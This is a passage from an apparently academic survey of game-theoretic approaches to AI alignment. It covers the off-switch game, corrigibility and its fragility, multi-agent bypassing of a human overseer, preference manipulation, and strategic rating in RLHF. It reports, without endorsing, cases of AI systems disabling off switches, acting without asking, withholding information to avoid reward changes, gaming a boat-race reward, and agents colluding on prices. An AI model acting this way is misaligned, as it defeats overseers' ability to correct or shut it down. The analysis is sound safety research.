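The solution concept is the weakest part of the specification. The paper seeks the pair of policies with the highest expected reward, and proves that finding it reduces to a one-agent problem in which the robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ. But this pair is the best the players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the game begins. Suppose a person can show a robot a red or a green card to ask for tea or coffee. "Red means tea" and "red means coffee" are equally good conventions, but if the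 person uses one and the robot the other, every order is wrong. As in the mammoth hunt, identical payoffs do not determine which equilibrium the players reach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this problem to future work.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives the human and the assistant in a repeated game separate learning rules that together approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best achievable value. The average shortfall from that level shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4) over T rounds, or to about T^(−1/2) if the players start with a shared code linking human actions to assistant policies. Over 10,000 rounds, these factors are 0.1 and 0.01. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are the same, and most theorists believe they are different. The guarantee requires the human to follow the prescribed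 learning rule, which real users will not do exactly.

Computation also limits the approach. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), which presents a method for larger games, most earlier work used small grid worlds with about ten or fewer possible reward parameters. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) solves a class of assistance games exactly, but only where a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty.

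### The off-switch game

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it, modify it or switch it off. The usual definition, from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, requires an agent to shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, and to have no incentive to prevent the press or to press the button itself. Any sub-agents it creates must also obey shutdown commands. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates the problem of shutdown from a broader problem that also covers honesty and the repair of safety measures. It also drops the requirement that an agent never cause a shutdown request, since an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps should encourage one.

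Most goals give an agent a reason to resist shutdown, because it cannot achieve them once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) shows that uncertainty about the goal can instead give the agent a reason to allow shutdown. In the game, a robot can take an action immediately and bypass its off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide whether to allow it. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the human, and only the human knows which.

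| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If it is worth −6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who never errs | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Wait for a human who errs with probability e | 10(1 − e) | −6e | 5 − 8e |

The robot gains 3 more by waiting for an error-free human than by acting, because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. If the human makes mistakes with probability e, waiting is better than acting when 5 − 8e > 2, or e < 0.375.

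The incentive depends on the link between the human's decision and the value of the action. If lightning disabled the robot half the time regardless of that value, waiting would be worth 1, and the robot would do better to protect itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value will wait only for a human who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a human of limited rationality who sends the AI messages about their preferences. The AI leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

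The incentive to defer also fades as the robot learns. If evidence raises the probability that the action is good from 50% to 90%, the robot defers only if the human errs at most 6.25% of the time. At 99%, the limit is about 0.6%. Deferring less is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But an assistant that has learned a lot about its user also has less reason to defer to them. Keeping the robot artificially uncertain would restore the incentive but make the robot less useful, because it is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

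Small changes to the rules can remove the incentive too. In *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot can learn only from the human's decision. With another source of information, it might disable its switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* adds that an assistant can stop being corrigible if the game repeats or if getting human feedback reduces the payoff. In the example, a robot that is 90% sure the action is good gains only 0.6 by waiting for an error-free human, so acting is better if getting the feedback reduces the payoff by more than 0.6.

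*The Oversight Game* (2025), by Overman and Bayati, extends the model to many steps. At each step the AI either acts or asks. It asks because of the rewards it has learned to expect, so it doesn't need to be uncertain about the human's goals. This avoids the problem of fading uncertainty, but the designer must again choose rewards that make asking worthwhile.

### Errors in the prior

The theorem requires the robot's prior to include the truth. Suppose a programming error makes the robot certain that the action in the table is worth +10, so that no human objection can change its estimate. If the human errs 1% of the time, the robot values waiting at 9.9 and acting at 10. It therefore acts, although acting is really worth 2 on average.

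*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error makes a robot disregard what the human says. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky plan is worth 2 − 52θ, so either 2 or −50, and a safe plan is worth 1. In 10% of cases the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot calculates the risky plan's value as 2 + 52θ. It then prefers the risky plan whatever the human says and whatever it learns about θ. The result is a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. All the other cases together can contribute at most 1.45, so the overall expected value is negative.

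Adding a shutdown button does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot expects to gain by continuing. If obedience is hard-coded, the human can ask for the safe plan and press the button if the robot starts on the risky one. This strategy yields 0.9 on average. But the loss returns if the robot can choose a route on which nobody can press the button.

Carey also considers giving the robot, on shutdown, the reward it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit, such as spare parts from the dismantled button. People need an off switch most when other safeguards have failed, so Carey argues that it should depend on something simple, such as one small verified module, rather than on an entire prior being correct. This is a strong objection to relying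 on uncertainty alone, but a designer can still use an assistance game to learn what people want and combine it with a hard-coded switch.

### How people make mistakes

A robot also needs to know how reliable the human is. In the off-switch example, a robot that assumes an error rate of 40% when the true rate is 10% acts at once and earns 2, when waiting would have earned 4.2. If it assumes 10% and the true rate is 60%, it waits and earns 0.2 instead of 2. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) proves that for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, five statistics determine what the robot will do. A designer therefore needs good estimates of those five statistics rather than a complete model of human error.

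These estimates are hard to infer from behaviour. A common model assumes that a person approves an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and β measures how error-prone the person is. Someone who approves 75% of the time has U/β of about 1.1. They could be a careful person (β = 1) who values the action at 1.1 or an erratic person (β = 10) who values it at 11. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the standard models of human choice are wrong in most applications, and that wrong models can lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

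*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection, drawing on Isaiah Berlin's view that some human values have no common measure. Someone choosing between two careers, for instance, may find neither better and yet not be indifferent, since a small pay rise in one would not settle the choice. If Berlin is right, the person has no single utility function for the robot to discover. Being uncertain about which function is correct still presupposes that one of them is.

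Benavoli and colleagues extend their analysis to options that a person cannot compare, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues further for modelling preferences as incomplete. The framework can therefore accommodate at least part of Berlin's point. The later paper's basic model still assumes that both players know the prior over preferences and the amount of noise in the human's choices.

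### Unequal information

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files, and an AI assistant has obtained code to do it. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the payoff from running the code. The payoff from not running it is 0.

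| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is 2, for an overall average of 1. The assistant can do better by running the older code without asking and waiting only with the newer code. The older code then gives 3 or −1, and the newer code gives 5 if approved and 0 if refused, for an average of 1.75. This is the best the pair can do, so an assistant with the right goal sometimes acts without asking because this benefits the person, even if the person is perfectly rational.

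If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, the person could decide correctly every time. The average would rise to 2, and the assistant could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove that either player can safely leave the decision to the other if it can communicate everything it has observed. More communication never lowers the pair's expected payoff, but adding a limited channel or giving the human better information can make the assistant defer less often. How often an AI defers is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves people, although a regulator might still prefer more deference to guard against errors in the prior.

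*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) shows that an AI's decision to ask the human can convey information. If the AI asks only in one kind of situation, the human can infer from the request that this situation has arisen. If it asks every time, the human may have to choose between approving everything, which makes asking pointless, and blocking good proposals along with bad ones.

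### Preferences that change

The parameter θ stays fixed throughout an assistance game, but people's preferences change, and an AI system can be one of the causes. Suppose someone values an evening of cooking at 3 and an evening of short videos at 2. An assistant can use one evening, with a value of 0, to make videos more appealing, after which the person values each evening of videos at 6. Ten evenings of cooking are worth 30. Nine evenings of videos after the change are worth 9 × 6 = 54 by the person's new preferences and 9 × 2 = 18 by the old ones. An assistant that maximizes total satisfaction, scoring each evening by the person's preferences at that time, will change the person's tastes. Scoring every evening by the original preferences prevents this, but the assistant would then also refuse to help someone learn to enjoy a difficult hobby.

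*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models such cases with Markov decision processes in which the reward function can change and the AI can influence how it changes. It compares eight definitions of alignment for this setting. Each one either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be useful. The paper concludes that a straightforward solution may not exist.

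This problem is harder to fix than a wrong prior. More data would help a robot learn a fixed θ, but it cannot determine whether a person's earlier or later preferences should count. The influence also affects oversight, because an assistant that can change what a person wants can change when that person presses the off switch.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) collects evidence that existing platforms already have such effects. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. In a randomised study before the 2018 US election, people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. This is indirect evidence that platforms change what people want, because expressed emotion and polarisation are not preferences. The evidence does show that an automated system can affect many users without trying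 to persuade them of anything.

### Several people and many objectives

With more than one human, the robot has no single θ to learn. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that maximises the sum of several people's payoffs after watching each of them choose. Theorems about voting apply to such games, and people may have reason to misrepresent their preferences, a problem discussed in the next section.

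In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) studies how much even honest participants need to communicate. The model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, each of which assigns a score from 0 to 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents begin with different priors and information, and they exchange messages about the scores they expect. They succeed if, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ. Unlike the assistance game, this setting does not require a common prior.

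Nayebi proves that in the worst case, any method needs at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits of communication, even if the agents have unlimited computing power. With ten objectives, five agents and a tolerance of 0.001, the formula gives about 2,500, leaving aside a constant factor. With ten agents it gives about 10,000, which is no more than a long paragraph of text. This bound is therefore an obstacle only if the number of objectives or agents is enormous, for instance if people need a separate objective for nearly every situation.

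The number of states, D, matters more. For a natural class of methods in which each message changes beliefs only gradually and the agents first establish a common prior, the bound rises to the order of M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the priors start. Thirty yes-or-no features give about a billion states, so with one objective, two agents and ν = 0.1, the first term alone is over 400 million. Agreement is still possible in principle, because Nayebi also gives a procedure that always succeeds, using at most on the order of M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages.

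Agents with limited computing power can need exponentially more time. They learn about one another by sampling, and two agents whose priors differ only about a one-in-a-million event may need about a million samples to notice the difference. Nayebi calculates that one procedure could take a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits, even for two agents, one objective and loose tolerances. That figure is an upper limit for a procedure that makes limited agents look almost exactly like perfect reasoners, so a less demanding method might be far quicker. The sampling result is more worrying because rare events are often the dangerous ones.

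Agreement stays feasible if there are few objectives and the state space is small or has structure that the agents can exploit. Nayebi recommends settling on a short list of values and concentrating tests on the situations where mistakes would do the most harm. Agents with limited computing power must also be able to score states and sample one another's beliefs, and any noise in their messages must be of a suitable kind. The bounds describe the hardest cases, so they do not show that agreeing on actual human values, which overlap a great deal, is equally hard. They also assume honest agents, and strategic misreporting could make agreement harder.

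In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi proposes corrigibility as one such short list. No single unrestricted reward can guarantee all of Soares and colleagues' conditions, because a large enough task reward could outweigh them. The proposed agent therefore has five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing its task. The safety objectives test only the agent's current step, which largely addresses the common worry that an agent with strict priorities will spend all its effort on tiny improvements to the first. Nobody yet knows how to train a large language model to follow such an ordering reliably.

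### Corrigible agents in a group

These off-switch models all have one AI system. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) adds a second agent that can also ask a human for supervision, and derives what an agent must believe to remain corrigible when facing an adversary. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) examines more generally whether a group of corrigible agents is corrigible.

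All agents choose simultaneously whether to act, wait or switch off. One human oversees them, knows the true payoffs and makes mistakes according to the formula with β above. An agent is individually corrigible if, when all the other agents are off, waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching off. The group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and, in every pure equilibrium, waiting is at least as good for each agent as its other options.

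For a single agent whose belief about an action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Agrawal and colleagues prove that it is corrigible exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

With σ² and β both equal to 1, the agent waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

When two agents both act, the result depends on how the values of their actions combine. If the values add up, individual corrigibility is both necessary and sufficient for group corrigibility, because the second agent's choice adds the same amount to each of the first agent's options and doesn't change how they compare. If the values don't add up, an agent that expects the other to act must consider its marginal contribution z, which is the value of both acting minus the value of the other acting alone. It waits only if z passes the single-agent test.

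In the paper's example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them, and the result is worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the values of the two campaigns run alone. Each agent expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other, with a variance of 1. Both agents are individually corrigible because 0.48 is below 0.5. Each cell of the table gives agent 1's expected value first and agent 2's second.

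| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 acts, agent 1's marginal contribution is 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. Agent 1 expects this to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32, so the limit for waiting is 0.16. Because the expected contribution exceeds that limit, agent 1 acts rather than risk the human choosing to run only the other campaign. Agent 2 reasons the same way. The only pure equilibrium is for both to bypass the human, even though both expect to do better if both wait. This proves the general theorem that individually corrigible agents can form a group in which waiting is not the only equilibrium, or not an equilibrium at all.

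In this example, both agents want to push their own campaign past the human only because they disagree about which campaign is good. Agents with the same beliefs can also both bypass the human if their actions are worth more together. Suppose both agents expect each action to be worth 0.4, with a variance of 1, and acting together adds a bonus of 0.15. Each agent is corrigible alone, but if one acts, the other's marginal contribution has a mean of 0.55, which is above the limit, so both acting is an equilibrium.

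In an example from an earlier version of the paper, two countries' AI systems detect a cyber threat, and each can respond at once or wait for its government. If both wait, each gets 6, and if both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Agrawal and colleagues note that waiting together is still an equilibrium, as is acting together. If we ignore the option of switching off, each system waits only if it thinks the other is more than one third likely to wait. An inspector who tested either system alone would find it corrigible but would not learn how likely it thinks the other is to wait.

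Small departures from the additive case break the guarantee only for agents close to the limit, although Agrawal and colleagues describe the case as a knife-edge for agents in general. In the example with the bonus, an agent with a mean of 0.4 still waits if the bonus is below 0.1, so agents with some margin can tolerate some interaction between their actions. The model has a single overseer and no communication between the agents. Allowing them to signal that they will wait could either help or create new opportunities to mislead. Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing systems so that their effects are nearly additive, or rewarding agents so that each one accounts for its effect on the others.

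## Designing the rules instead of the agents

Agrawal and colleagues suggest rewarding each agent for its effect on the others, which changes the agents' payoffs rather than how they reason. Economists call this approach mechanism design. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants report or do into an outcome. Auctions, elections, and procedures for training a model on people's ratings are all mechanisms. The designer starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested participants will produce it.

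The main obstacle is private information. A participant's type is whatever it alone knows about itself, usually how much it values each outcome. In the bargaining example, player 2 gained by hiding that it could use at most 6. A mechanism is incentive compatible if each participant does best by reporting its type honestly. In the weaker version, honesty is a best response when everyone else is honest. The stronger version, called strategyproofness, requires honesty to be a best response whatever the others report.

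### The second-price auction

Suppose three companies' agents want the same hour on a computing cluster, and the hour is worth 8 to the first company, 5 to the second and 3 to the third. In a second-price auction, each agent submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their true values, the first agent wins, pays 5 and gains 3.

No agent can do better by lying, because its own bid determines only whether it wins, and the others' bids set the price. If the first agent bid more than 8, it would still pay 5. If it bid less than 5, it would lose an hour that is worth 8 to it and that it could have had for 5. The second agent could win only by bidding above 8, and would then pay 8 for an hour worth 5 to it. The same reasoning applies to any set of bids, so the auction is strategyproof. If winners paid their own bids, the first agent would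 want to bid just over 5 and would have to guess the others' bids.

According to the revelation principle, any outcome that a mechanism produces in equilibrium can also be produced by one that asks participants for their types and has honest reporting as an equilibrium. The new mechanism applies each participant's old strategy to the type it reports. For example, suppose two bidders compete in an auction where the winner pays its own bid, and their values are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 10. In equilibrium, each bids half its value. A designer could instead ask for the values and charge the higher bidder half of what it reports. A bidder with a value of 8 would then report 8 and pay 4 if it won, as before. The principle is most useful for proving limits, because an outcome that cannot be achieved through honest reporting in equilibrium cannot be achieved in equilibrium by any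 other mechanism.

### Raters who exaggerate

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that raters who understand how the developer combines their answers have a reason to answer strategically, which makes data collection a mechanism design problem.

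Suppose three raters want a chatbot's level of caution set at 2, 4 and 9, and each prefers settings closer to their own. If the developer averages their reports, honest reports give 5, but the third rater can raise the average to 9 by reporting 21. If the developer uses the median instead, honest reports give 4, and the third rater can't gain by misreporting, because any report of 4 or more leaves the median at 4 and any lower report reduces it.

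Restricting reports to a scale from 0 to 10 limits how much a rater can distort the average, but raters still have an incentive to misreport. In equilibrium, the first rater reports 0, the third reports 10, and the second, who wants 4, reports 2, which makes the average 4.

Real raters usually compare answers instead of reporting numbers. The standard method of learning from their comparisons uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a single score and assumes that people are more likely to prefer an answer the further its score exceeds the other's. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the reward model can give each answer any score, it ranks answers by how often raters prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative, which is the same ranking that the Borda count, a voting rule, produces.

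The Borda count is easy to manipulate. Suppose two of three raters rank four answers in the order A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D. A wins 8 of its 9 comparisons and B wins 7, so A comes first. If the third rater instead reports B, C, D, A, then A wins only 6 and B comes first.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that one strategic rater can make the policy learned by an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In one example, two raters each care about a different quality. Answer a scores ½ on both qualities, while answer b scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. If both raters report honestly, the method picks answer a, which has a total value of 1, compared with ¾ for answer b. But if the first rater claims to dislike the second quality, this cancels out the second rater's preference and the method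 picks answer b. The first rater's payoff rises from ½ to ¾, and the second rater's falls from ½ to 0.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that voting rules in general have this problem. Their theorem covers rules that pick one outcome from voters' reported rankings without using chance, and it assumes that voters may have any ranking. If at least three outcomes can win and no voter can ever gain by misreporting, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter always gets their favourite among the outcomes that can win.

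A developer choosing among three or more model behaviours therefore cannot have a strategyproof rule that accepts every possible ranking, avoids chance and gives more than one rater a say. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem to show that, in the worst case, a strategyproof RLHF method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare, or 10% with ten raters. A developer who wants honest reports has to relax one of the assumptions.

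One possibility is to restrict the preferences that raters are assumed to have. The median is strategyproof when each rater has one ideal setting and likes other settings less the further they are from it. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this idea to answers with many features. Their method estimates how much each rater values every feature, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable estimates consistent with the data. A rater can still gain a little by lying, but collecting 100 times as many comparisons reduces the proven upper limit on that gain to about a tenth of its size. The policy also approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. The proof assumes that the developer can adjust each feature independently, but in a real model, making answers shorter may also make them less thorough.

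The rules can also use chance, as the random-dictator rule did in the simulation of countries. Nobody gains by lying under that rule, because a report does not affect the chance of being picked and an honest one gives the chosen rater the best result. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that, in their model, a single AI that varies its answers can match the expected results of such a lottery, at least to any desired accuracy. They also calculate how much welfare a random dictatorship loses in four sets of human choices, compared with the policy that maximises average welfare.

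| Choices | Welfare lost |
|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7% |
| Which chatbot answer is better | 26.0% |
| Who should receive donated food | 31.0% |
| Whom to save in trolley problems | 41.8% |

Losses can be much greater when a few people care strongly, because a random dictatorship ignores how strong preferences are. Suppose one person gains 100 from option A, while nine others gain 1 each from option B. A random dictatorship chooses A 10% of the time, so the total gain averages 18.1, compared with 100 if A were always chosen.

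Wojtowicz and colleagues also find conditions under which ordinary RLHF is strategyproof. In their model, the system chooses between two answers at a time, and each rater consistently picks the answer they prefer. The trained system reproduces the raters' split, so if 60% prefer an answer, it gives that answer about 60% of the time. An honest vote always shifts the probability in the voter's favour, and exaggeration has no further effect. The earlier examples differ because the system always gives the highest-scoring answer, so a lie can change which answer wins.

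Payments are a third way out, because they make exaggeration costly. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, also from the simulation of countries, generalises the second-price auction by charging each participant for the loss its presence causes the others. In the example with ten people, it chooses A, which has the higher total value. The person who wants A pays 9, the total loss to the other nine. Someone who valued A at only 5 could win by claiming 100, but would then pay 9. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) cites several proposals for paying raters in ways that encourage honesty. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

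### Losses when raters are honest

Combining preferences can go wrong even if nobody lies, because a comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the resulting loss by a method's distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare the method achieves. Distortion depends on a parameter η that describes how sharply people's choices respond to differences in value. When η is large, RLHF without a penalty for departing from the original model has a distortion of at least about η.

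Nash learning from human feedback reduces this to about η/2, the lowest possible for any method that uses one comparison per rater. It looks for a policy whose answers raters prefer to any other policy's at least half the time. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so no answer beats both others. In this case, Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time.

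The ranking also depends on which answers raters compare. Suppose three of five raters prefer A to B, so A comes first. The developer then adds a near-copy of B that every rater considers slightly worse than B. A now wins 6 of its 10 comparisons and B wins 7, so B comes first. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but the developer still has to specify how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

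Reward models that score answers using a limited set of features can rank an answer above one that every rater prefers to it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that reweighting the training comparisons can prevent this. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a learning algorithm that violates unanimous and majority preferences less often than the standard method.

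### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A designer may want other properties besides honesty. *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Hyland, 2026) also lists individual rationality, which means that nobody does worse by taking part than by staying out, and budget balance, which means that the mechanism does not run at a loss. Another is efficiency, which in a sale means that the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

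Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, even for a simple sale, there may be no mechanism that makes honesty an equilibrium, leaves both parties willing to take part whatever their values, avoids outside subsidies, and produces a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does. The theorem applies to one buyer and one seller with a single item, each of whom knows only their own value for it. Their values are drawn independently from known distributions with positive density over overlapping ranges, and both want to maximise their expected monetary gain.

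Suppose both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the seller's value is 6 and the buyer's is 8. Under one honest and efficient rule, the buyer pays the seller's value and the seller receives the buyer's. The buyer pays 6 and the seller gets 8, so someone else has to supply the other 2. A fixed price of 5 needs no subsidy, but the seller refuses it, so they miss a gain of 2. On average, the fixed price captures 75% of the possible gains. The best mechanism without a subsidy captures about 84%, by allowing a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 2.5.

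The theorem means that two companies' AI agents cannot be certain of finding every worthwhile deal, however clever they are and however long they negotiate, if how much each company values a deal stays private and either can walk away. The revelation principle extends this result to every form of bargaining. Subsidising the deals or compelling the companies to take part could avoid the problem. The agents might also be able to reveal the private information by letting each other inspect their instructions, although a company may not want to disclose the most it would pay. Otherwise, the companies must accept losing some worthwhile deals.

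### No rulebook covers every contingency

These theorems cover only the actions in the model. For example, the proof that the second-price auction is strategyproof does not cover a bidder that breaks into the auction server and deletes the other bids.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that designers cannot close every such gap. A complete contract would specify what an agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Economists have long considered such contracts practically impossible, because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some of the relevant facts. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, since the parties probably did not intend it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop.

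Reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons. When OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, the system circled around targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. A worker brings their own interests to an employment contract, while a designer sets an AI system's goal. But once the system pursues a reward that differs from what people want, its interests conflict with theirs. A capable system that expects the designer to change the reward might withhold information to prevent the change.

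People can use incomplete contracts because courts, customs and shared expectations fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI systems that can infer the implied terms. Designers can also plan to revise the rules later or appoint a judge to decide unforeseen cases. These remedies are reasonable, but they change the game. A participant that can influence the judge or expects a revision has new reasons to act strategically, and a proof about the original rules does not account for those reasons.

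### Checking the equilibria

The designer of a set of rules can try to check what rational agents will do under them. In rational verification, the designer writes a required property in a formal logic and checks whether it holds when the agents play a Nash equilibrium. The logic is often linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". Hyland defines the two main questions in rational verification.

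- E-Nash: does the property hold in at least one equilibrium?
- A-Nash: does it hold in every equilibrium?

For the two agents that share a public server, the property might be "both agents always send requests at a modest rate". If they interact repeatedly and are patient enough, this property holds in the equilibrium where each cooperates until the other defects, but fails in the one where both always defect. The answer to E-Nash is therefore yes, and the answer to A-Nash is no. A designer who has checked only E-Nash knows that good behaviour is possible but still faces the problem of equilibrium selection.

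Checking can take a very long time. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* that with linear temporal logic (LTL) the main questions are 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time can grow roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the problem. This number is about 4 billion for n = 5 and has 309 digits for n = 10. Checking an LTL property without considering the agents' incentives needs only polynomial memory.

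Using a simpler logic reduces the computation needed. Gutierrez and colleagues study GR(1), a part of LTL for expressing conditions of the form "if certain things keep happening, certain other things will too", such as "if both agents keep sending requests, the server keeps answering both". With such formulas, rational verification needs only polynomial memory in several settings and polynomial time in some. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) presents EVE, a tool for answering both questions for small formal models.

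A company usually controls only its own agent. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) studies whether a fixed program achieves its goal against every rational response by the other agents. That question is closer to what a developer needs to know before releasing a product, but answering it still requires a formal description of the other agents' goals, and language models do not reliably play equilibria.

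If the check fails, the designer can change the incentives. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a fine of more than 1 for defecting makes cooperation the dominant action, so mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium and the answer to both questions is yes. Hyland studies more general schemes, including taxes set in advance, taxes that change as the game proceeds, and methods that search for suitable incentives automatically.

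### When the participants are AI agents

Most of these results assume the designer knows how many participants there are, but software can take part under many names. If the rater who wants a caution level of 9 adds two copies, the reports become 2, 4, 9, 9 and 9, and the median rises from 4 to 9.

A bidder can gain from using extra identities when the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule sells several items, though not in a second-price auction for one item, where a second bid can only raise the price it pays. Suppose agent 1 values a pair of servers at 10, agent 2 values the pair at 8, and neither has any use for a single server. With honest bids, agent 1 wins. But agent 2 can pose as two bidders that each offer 11 for one server, and together they outbid agent 1. The rule charges each winner only for what the other bidders lose because it took part. If either false bidder had stayed away, the other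 would still have won with its bid of 11, so agent 2 gets the pair for free, although agent 1 values it more.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) lists changeable identities among the open problems in preventing collusion and cites a proposal for permanent cryptographic identities. Such identities could stop one company from entering a thousand agents only if they showed which principal each agent serves.

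Side agreements are another weakness. In the auction for cluster time, the second agent could agree to bid less than 3. The price would fall from 5 to the third agent's bid of 3, and the first agent could share the saving of 2 with the second. So the auction is strategyproof for individual bidders but not for groups. The median rule also resists manipulation by groups, as long as their members cannot pay one another. AI agents that can read each other's code or sign automatic contracts could make such deals easily, and the next section describes Claude agents that colluded on prices. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) provides a benchmark of whether language models can find ways to gain by misreporting their preferences in elections.

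Mechanism design also treats types as fixed, but training can change what an agent wants. Suppose the third rater sends an AI agent to report on their behalf and trains it to want a caution level of 21. If the developer averages the reports, the agent honestly reports 21 and the rater gets 9. A test of the agent's honesty would not detect the manipulation. Taking the median instead removes the rater's reason to train the agent this way, because changing the agent's preference has the same effect as lying. But no reporting rule helps much if the resulting AI system later changes what the raters themselves want.

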